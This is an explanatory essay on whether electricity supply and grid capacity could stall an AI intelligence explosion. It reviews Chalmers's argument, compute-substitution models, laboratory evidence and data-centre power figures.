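# Electricity and grid capacity as limits on an intelligence explosion

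## The argument that electricity could stall an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress in AI accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. AI companies now have their models do a growing part of their research, so people have a practical reason to ask what might stop or slow such a process. Electricity is a common answer, because the chips that run AI in data centres need power, and power plants, transmission lines and grid connections take years to build. If faster progress requires many more chips, a process that might otherwise take months would have to wait for construction.

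*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become literally infinite. In his account, the explosive equations may fit for a while before some limit that they leave out takes over. Electricity is one candidate for that limit.

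### Feedback loops and compute

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each new chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. Each loop takes longer than the one before. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip design into production and making a stock of the chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to automate the three in the same order, because software work is entirely virtual while chip production needs capable robots.

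A power shortage would affect these loops unequally. A company can improve its software using chips it already has running. It can also replace older chips with better ones, which may do more computation with the same power. But running more chips takes more power, unless each chip uses less. The chip production loop, which already has the longest delays, is therefore also the most vulnerable to a power shortage.

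Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in operations (FLOP) or operations per second. AI research uses it to train the finished model (training compute), to try out ideas (experimental compute), and to run existing models, including models that do research (inference compute). Experiments have taken by far the largest share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The balance may be shifting toward inference. Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though the starting share is not public.

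With a fixed power supply, a laboratory could run more AI researchers only by running fewer experiments. If the two are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, the extra researchers would mostly wait for results. How far one can substitute for the other is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues review attempts to measure this, but the results were inconclusive.

### Power and energy

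Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data centre that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, puts the power of American AI data centres at 5 GW in 2025. At full power all year, they would use about 44 TWh, a little less than New York City uses.

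A country may generate ample energy over a year and still be unable to deliver another gigawatt to a particular site when demand peaks. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the American problem as one of getting existing electricity to the data centres.

Limited power restricts how many operations computers can perform per second, but it doesn't cap the total they can eventually perform. With the same chips at the same efficiency, a calculation takes twice as long on half the power. The immediate effect of a shortage is therefore delay, and the claim that it would halt an intelligence explosion needs further argument.

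### Where resource limits fall in Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the intelligence explosion its best-known formal statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI for systems of at least human level, AI+ for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for systems as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he adds the proviso "absent defeaters" to every line:

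1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers's conclusion depends heavily on the qualification "absent defeaters." He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He avoids the broader definition, anything that would prevent the explosion, because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

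He sorts the obstacles to an explosion into three groups. Structural obstacles make the self-amplification itself fail, for instance because each gain in intelligence yields a smaller gain in the next generation. Correlation obstacles arise if few other interesting capacities grow along with the one that amplifies itself. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which may be motivational (nobody wants to build the next system, or somebody forbids it) or situational. A shortage of electricity would be a situational defeater, since these "include disasters and resource limitations". In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, he again groups resource limitations with catastrophes.

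Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature stall because resources such as energy run short, and says the same could happen to an intelligence explosion. He doubts it will, because foreseeable energy resources will probably suffice for many generations of AI+, and AI+ systems will probably find new ways to exploit energy. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational.

Chalmers's reassurance about the amount of energy that exists does not quite answer the electricity argument, which is about how quickly anyone can deliver power to a site full of chips. He also stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, so a ten-year wait for power lines would not undermine his argument. That wait would matter a great deal, though, to anyone who expects the step from automated research to superintelligence to take a year or two.

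In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Chalmers writes that there is a blurry line between circumstances that block a capacity and circumstances which mean that the capacity was never there, and that resource limitations "might be classed on either side of this line". The difference was unimportant for his purposes, but it matters for electricity. If AI systems can work out a better successor and lack only the power to train it, the shortage is a defeater, and the obstacle disappears when the power arrives. If they cannot find the better design without vastly more experiments, the shortage limits self-amplification itself, and his third premise is in doubt.

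### The argument in five premises

Chalmers gives energy two sentences. Spelled out for the present case, the argument has five premises:

1. Continued acceleration needs fast-growing compute.
2. More compute needs more power, because gains in efficiency fall short.
3. The grid cannot supply that power in time.
4. Off-grid power and other locations cannot fill the gap in time.
5. Automated research cannot itself remove the delay soon.

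Premise 1 is the one on which an intelligence explosion differs from an ordinary industrial boom. Ord sets out a simple model in which AI does all the research. Total research labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute given to research and A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling either one doubles the workforce. A power shortage holds down C and leaves A free to rise. Efficiency then grows at the rate

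dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity, λ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β (above 0) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With compute frozen, growth is still faster than exponential whenever λ exceeds β. In that case, premise 1 is false for as long as the relation holds. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate. But the model has no separate term for experiments, which makes the software-only case look stronger.

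Premise 2 depends on the demand for compute growing faster than the computation that hardware delivers per watt, since electricity use would otherwise not rise. Premises 3 and 4 divide the electricity supply into the public grid and the alternatives to it: generators at the data centre, sites next to existing power plants, and other countries. Premise 5 is meant to answer Chalmers's reply that highly capable AI would solve the energy problem too. Defending it requires arguing that the delay lies in permits, factories and physical labour, where better ideas help only slowly.

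The last three premises include the words "in time" or "soon", so whether they hold depends on how fast the explosion would otherwise go. New American power projects take a median of about five years to go from applying for a grid connection to operating, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills 2026). That is far too slow for an explosion that would take one year, but only a minor obstacle to one that would take fifteen. A faster explosion makes it easier to show that new power would come too late, but the fastest kind is driven by software and needs new power the least.

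### Four different conclusions

People who say electricity will stop an intelligence explosion may mean that it prevents the explosion, caps it, slows it, or only delays its start. These claims require different premises, and some require much weaker ones than others.

Prevention is the most demanding claim. It requires all five premises to hold from the beginning and without a time limit. There can be no period of acceleration on existing chips, and "not in time" has to mean something close to "never", which a queue of five or even fifteen years does not establish.

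A cap means that the explosion begins and then levels off. Ord gives the standard picture, in which exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, is often the early part of an S-curve, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which looks nearly the same at first and flattens out at the height K. The effect depends on how high K is, since a plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting point would still leave room for an enormous rise. Finite energy guarantees some ceiling, and this requires only the first two premises, not any claim about grids or queues. But that ceiling is remote, since Forethought estimates that chip production could expand about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and by a further factor of a billion with all the energy of the sun. A ceiling low enough to matter soon lasts only until new supply arrives, and it requires all five premises, though premise 1 only has to become true once the easy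 software gains run out.

Weak versions of the premises are enough for limited power to slow the explosion rather than stall it. Compute has to be useful for progress, but not indispensable. Efficiency gains, the grid and alternatives to the grid must together leave some shortfall, and AI must not close it immediately. Progress could still accelerate under these conditions, but less steeply than with ample power.

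A delayed start requires a different argument. Automated research cannot begin until somebody builds systems good enough to do it, and that may take larger training runs and more experiments than current power supplies allow. This argument needs premises 2, 3 and 4 to hold for the years before the threshold. It does not need premise 1 as stated, because it does not depend on what acceleration requires once under way, and premise 5 is barely relevant before automated researchers exist. Someone who thinks that software alone could drive an explosion can therefore still expect electricity to postpone it. Cunningham and colleagues find in a rough calibration that the feedback from AI into AI research is strengthening but not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, so a delay remains possible.

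*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a numerical example to show how the same constraint can lead to different outcomes. In the example, software advances on its own schedule, but nobody can deploy a new capability until physical infrastructure, including power, supports the compute it requires. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of human-level general AI and that physical capacity grows by about 28% a year. The outcome then depends on headroom, defined as available compute divided by the compute human-level AI requires, measured when the software reaches that level. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure never delays deployment. With a headroom of 2, human-level AI arrives on schedule but superintelligence is delayed. With a headroom of 0.75, both are delayed.

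In Burtsev's scenario, capacity reaches the hundredfold level ln(100/F)/0.25 years after the software reaches human level, where F is the headroom. This takes about 10 years with a headroom of 8 and nearly 16 with a headroom of 2. The software needs roughly 12 years, so only the smaller headroom delays it, by about four years. Burtsev presents all these values as illustrations, not estimates. His constraint limits what people can deploy but does not change the strength of the feedback, although he notes that compute can strengthen the feedback as well. Because experiments use so much of research compute, that second effect may well be the larger one.

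### Who presses the worry and who doubts it

Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, argues that the American grid cannot keep up with AI and that, without early investment, the scaling of American models will slow whether or not anyone decides to slow it. Jason Tofsky of Goldman Sachs, whom Mills quotes, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck". *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. The AI developer Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and calls meeting that need a significant challenge. All four claims concern the growth of computing in the United States, so they bear most directly on premises 2 and 3. The conclusion that an intelligence explosion would stall also depends on the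 other premises.

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Lovins (2025) calls AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain", estimates that technical efficiency is improving roughly fourfold a year, and fears that investors will build too much supply. The *Offgrid AI* white paper argues that private networks of solar panels and batteries can grow quickly without the grid. Horton replies that at gigawatt scale such networks need the same made-to-order transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, a specialist on Chinese technology, has the impression that AI companies in China regard energy as a "solved problem", so a shortage in one country would not necessarily limit AI everywhere. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) rejects the premise that there would be an intelligence explosion to stall, arguing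 that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

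## How far better software could go on a fixed power supply

Premise 1, that continued acceleration needs fast-growing compute, is false if better algorithms and data can keep progress accelerating on chips that already have power. That depends on how fast software improves and how much compute the research uses, and nobody has measured either well.

### More from the same chips

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Suppose a new method lets a laboratory match last year's model with a tenth of the compute. If the laboratory keeps using all its chips, it can now train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute a year earlier. Its effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, has grown tenfold on the same electricity. Better software also reduces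 the compute needed to run models. If each answer takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, collects estimates of how fast AI software improves. The main published estimates range from about 3-fold to 16-fold a year and mostly cover the early stage of training, on large bodies of text. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

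The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful within a few years. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and he concedes that correcting this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Simpler comparisons still suggest rapid progress. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

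Even a threefold gain each year multiplies effective compute by 27 over three years. Getting the same increase from more chips of the same kind would take 27 times the power. But laboratories' compute grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover, so the estimates do not directly show how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing.

### When progress would accelerate

Software can improve quickly without accelerating. In Ord's model, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates only if λ (how well extra researchers add up) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). Their ratio, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. Doubling the total research effort to date doubles the software's efficiency when r is 1 and quadruples it when r is 2.

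When λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. If one doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6, because the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. If β is 2 instead, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that the feedback could overcome the rising difficulty. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the evidence much less certain. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty ranges extend well below 1.

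Ho and Whitfill also try a measure of research effort based on OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual growth rates, compute grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1, which means software efficiency tripled each year. They put compute at about two thirds of research spending. Research effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, just under 1.

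Neither measure captures all the relevant effort. Papers on language models leave out ideas that came from computer vision, and OpenAI's figures leave out the academic work it builds on. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now thinks, the same calculation gives an r of about 2. Acceleration is possible on these figures, as long as compute for research also keeps growing.

### The case that experiments need compute

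On a frozen power supply, the compute part of research effort stops growing and only the AI workforce can expand. Ho and Whitfill model this with the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which more labour always helps, but by less and less. Since compute makes up two thirds of research effort, freezing it cuts the effective returns to research, r, to a third of their previous value. An r of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and even the more generous r of 2 becomes 0.67, which is too low for acceleration. For the reduced r to exceed 1, software would have to be improving more than 30-fold a year, which is within Ho's range but far above his best guess.

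Experiments may be harder to replace than this formula allows. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If so, even an excellent team cannot tell which of its ideas are worth using until it tests them on many chips. As the easy ideas run out, the team needs more experiments to find each useful one.

Tom Davidson sets out a precise version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before arguing against it. It uses a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

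Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is cognitive labour and Y is the pace of software progress. α is the weight on compute relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace, however much labour there is.

If K and L are both scaled to 1 today, Y is also 1. With K held at 1, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks toward zero as L grows without limit. The bracket then shrinks toward 0.5, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Even with unlimited AI researchers of unlimited ability, software progress could be at most 32 times as fast as today. With ρ = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or less than 6.

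| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The elasticity of substitution in the table, σ, measures how far a firm shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. It is another way to express ρ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

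Davidson gives the range of economic estimates of ρ as −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They concluded that software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson is unsure how they got the tenfold figure, but an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's pace.

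The ceiling depends heavily on α, though Davidson treats it as less important than ρ and keeps it at 0.5. If laboratories spend their research budgets efficiently, α equals compute's share of that spending at the starting point. Ho and Whitfill put this share at about two thirds. With α = 2/3 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts the formula as a way to state the objection but doubts that values of ρ from manufacturing apply to AI research. Those values usually come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

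Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones suggests this is because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, which would bring ρ close to 0. This is plausible for planning and coding, but less clear for experiments that have to run for weeks, since faster thinking does not speed up the chips they run on.

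Davidson also mentions a thought experiment in which enough AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. This shows that the ceiling is not absolute in principle, but it doesn't help during a power shortage, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips and would need far more of them than the experiment they replaced.

Better researchers are a more practical way around the limit. The economic studies measure labour by the number of workers, but AI workers would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better judgement about what to test does reduce the number of experiments needed.

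Davidson makes the stronger point that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software does not increase their number. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest runs grew much faster than the world's total AI compute, so fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet software kept improving.

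His argument from the ceilings relies more on judgement. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited talent, such as shrinking experiments, stopping bad ones early and tuning every part of the system, he thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He also doubts that it is below 30, so he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. If α is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 needs a ρ of about −0.12, so his own reasoning would rule out the part of his range from −0.2 to about −0.12.

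Finally, Davidson points out that there are several routes to better AI, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. A company might, for example, build better tools around existing models or use those models to produce better training data. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block a software explosion early on but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. The table gives some support for this, since the gap between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 widens as labour grows. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 for the former and 32 for the latter. With a million times the labour, it is 24 and 1,000.

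### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate the elasticity of substitution using data from AI companies instead of factories. Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. For each observation, they compare research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, it can evidently use compute in place of employees.

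The baseline model estimates an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labour can make up for a shortage of compute, so this estimate would remove the ceiling. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier training runs, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

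The two results differ because they measure compute differently. The price of a computing operation has fallen steeply relative to wages, and research compute per employee has risen even faster than the price fell, which suggests that compute easily substitutes for labor. But when compute is measured in experiments near the size of the largest training runs, it has become more expensive relative to wages, because those runs have grown so much that each experiment costs more even on cheaper chips. Companies have still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as firms do when they cannot manage without something.

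Some evidence favors the pessimistic version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changes the estimate completely, when it should barely matter if raw compute were the right measure. But the pessimistic version also relies more heavily on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

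Later figures make that assumption look doubtful. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extend the OpenAI estimate of about 10% for final training runs to two Chinese companies, and get 22.6% of research and development compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Across the three companies, spending on everything else, including experiments and producing training data, was three to nine times the spending on final runs. A constant error in this ratio would drop out of the regression, but variation between companies or years would distort the elasticity.

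Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89. That is only about one standard error below 1, but an elasticity of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace if α is 0.5.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software-only explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves. If ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

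Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a much cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Improvements that only work at scale

Ho also argues in the 2026 Epoch AI essay that even if researchers could find every good idea with small experiments, some ideas would help only in large training runs. He draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000.

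Most of that gain came from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. So much of the seemingly steady progress may come from a few old inventions that helped more as companies built bigger models. If so, estimates of the returns to research mistakenly include gains that came from compute.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which it stays at T². A laboratory could then have the design for a much better system and lack only the compute to make it work.

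The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gundlach's team ran experiments of up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results by five orders of magnitude. Laboratories may also have found methods that suit large scale because they were planning to scale up. If compute were frozen, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, sees a closely related question as a crux of the debate. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, he asks whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones, or need a great deal of compute before anyone can see that they work.

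Better data may be a way around the problem. Ho points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does. AI systems might be able to build better training exercises for their successors without larger runs. But data could be a bottleneck too, and Ho and Whitfill thought in 2025 that a software explosion would be less likely if data played a large role.

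Ho leans against an explosion because he expects strong compute bottlenecks, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software in a year. Davidson, who is much more sympathetic to the idea, gives a 10–40% chance to a similar outcome, a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. Their views are closer than their arguments suggest, since both think compute would probably prevent an explosion of that size but don't think it's safe to assume so.

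### Moving chips from customers to research

A company with a fixed power supply can still give more of it to research. The latest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool for training, research and customers. It spent $8.95 billion on computing from January to June 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users took at most another $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

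If Anthropic turned away every customer and free user, its research compute would rise by a factor of at most 8.95/5.93, or about 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so this increase equals about four months of ordinary growth. A year earlier, turning away all users would have almost doubled Anthropic's research compute, because customers then took a larger share.

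Other companies have even less to gain. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute in the first three quarters of 2025 and $38 million on running models for users. Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on running models in the first half of that year. Moving all the compute used for running models to research would have given MiniMax about 27% more research compute and Z.ai about 5% more. These are all spending figures, so they are only a rough guide to power.

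A company would need a strong reason to give up its customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). But it could afford to lose that income for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, which would cover almost four years of operating costs at the first-half rate, though its contracts for new computing capacity would raise those costs. He also reads the prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this might well put research first, especially if a power shortage kept it from buying more compute with extra revenue.

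Reallocating research compute would gain less. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so cancelling all of them would have allowed about 10% more of everything else. Using chips more fully would also help, because research tends to leave more of their capacity idle than final training runs do. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its output this way.

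### What a frozen supply would stop

If the power supply stopped growing on the day AI systems took over all the research at the leading laboratories, software would still improve. AI researchers could clean up training data, design better training exercises, and make models run on less computing power, which would let them run more copies of themselves. But once companies had moved their spare chips and replaced the old ones, the largest training run would stop growing, and so would the number of experiments near that size.

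A rough calculation shows how software efficiency might grow after the freeze if compute and labour are complements. It assumes that efficiency triples each year before the freeze (a continuous growth rate of 1.1), that λ and β are both 1, and that AI researchers are plentiful enough from the first day for research to run at its ceiling. If the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, efficiency rises about 36-fold in the first year but only doubles in the second. If it is 5.7 times, efficiency rises about sevenfold in the first year and a little less than twofold in the second.

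In both cases the first year is much faster than today's tripling and the second is slower, because research effort has reached its limit by then while ideas keep getting harder to find. The first-year gain could also be much smaller, since the calculation allows no time for the number of AI researchers to build up and doesn't account for improvements that only work in larger training runs.

Premise 1 is probably wrong about the beginning of an intelligence explosion but probably right about its later stages. A fixed power supply would not prevent a burst of rapid progress, perhaps a very important one. Sustaining the acceleration on the same chips would require both unusually high returns to research and a way to do without most large experiments. Both are possible, but the evidence for either is weak.

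## How much electricity AI uses and how fast demand could grow

Premise 2 is that more compute needs more power. The first step in testing it is to estimate how much power AI uses now and how fast that could grow. Both are easier to measure than the returns to research, but the published figures cover very different things.

### From operations to watts

A data centre's power needs follow from a simple formula:

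facility power = computing rate ÷ (computation per watt × utilisation) × overhead

The computing rate is the number of operations per second that the work requires. Computation per watt is the number of operations per second a chip can perform at full speed for each watt it draws. Utilisation is the share of full speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Overhead accounts for all other power use, including the rest of the server, the network, cooling and losses in power conversion.

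EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives typical values in its white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which includes forecasts by Epoch AI. Training runs usually reach 30–40% utilisation. The rest of the server uses about as much power as the chips, and the building adds another 10–30% to the server's total. A facility therefore needs 2.2 to 2.6 watts for every watt its chips draw. This fits a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that chips take about 40% of the power in AI data centres.

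Grok 3, a model from the AI company xAI, illustrates the formula. Training it took about 4 × 10^26 operations over perhaps 120 days, or 3.9 × 10^19 operations per second. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which each draw 700 watts and can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^12 per watt. At 40% utilisation, the chips need about 68 MW. Multiplying by an overhead of 2.2 gives 150 MW, the peak capacity EPRI reports for the data centre that trained Grok 3.

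The amount of compute chips do per watt is the only term in the formula that can keep improving for long. Even perfect utilisation would only cut power to between 30% and 40% of its present level, and removing all overhead would only cut it by a little more than half.

### What AI uses now

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. A few months earlier, EPRI had assumed 10 GW for 2025, half of it in the United States. At the 60–70% annual growth that EPRI thought likely, 10 GW at the start of the year would have grown to about 17 GW by the end. Either companies built much faster than that or EPRI's 10 GW figure was too low.

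The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, includes all data centres in its figures, even those that store files and run websites. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts their capacity at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The IEA expects their electricity use to double to 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That implies they now use about 500 TWh a year, an average draw of 57 GW, which is a little less than half their capacity. Capacity matters most when a company is looking for a grid connection, while average draw matters more for fuel and emissions.

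The largest single site is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 MW as of November 2026, ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover IT power but not cooling, and total facility power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

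In August 2025, EPRI estimated that the largest training runs used 100–150 MW, compared with 22 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. Even 150 MW is half a percent of the 30 GW that AI data centres had by the end of 2025. Companies used the rest to serve customers, run experiments and train other models, and some of it belonged to companies that do not build leading models.

### How fast the largest sites and training runs are growing

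In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre by IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Comparing only the first and latest records, 237 MW in August 2024 and 1,037 MW by November 2026, gives a slower pace of about one doubling a year.

Sites under construction suggest a further slowdown. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. On the ten-month trend, the largest site would be well over 3 GW by then. But Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and a company could still begin a larger one or expand an existing campus.

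Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months. It has grown faster than the site's power because newer chips do more computation per watt.

EPRI calculates growth in the power needed for training runs by dividing the growth in compute by the growth in chip efficiency and run length. A longer run spreads the same number of operations over more days, so it needs fewer chips at once and less power. Each year, training compute grew about 4-fold, runs got 26% longer and chips became 40% more efficient. Power therefore grew by 4/(1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year.

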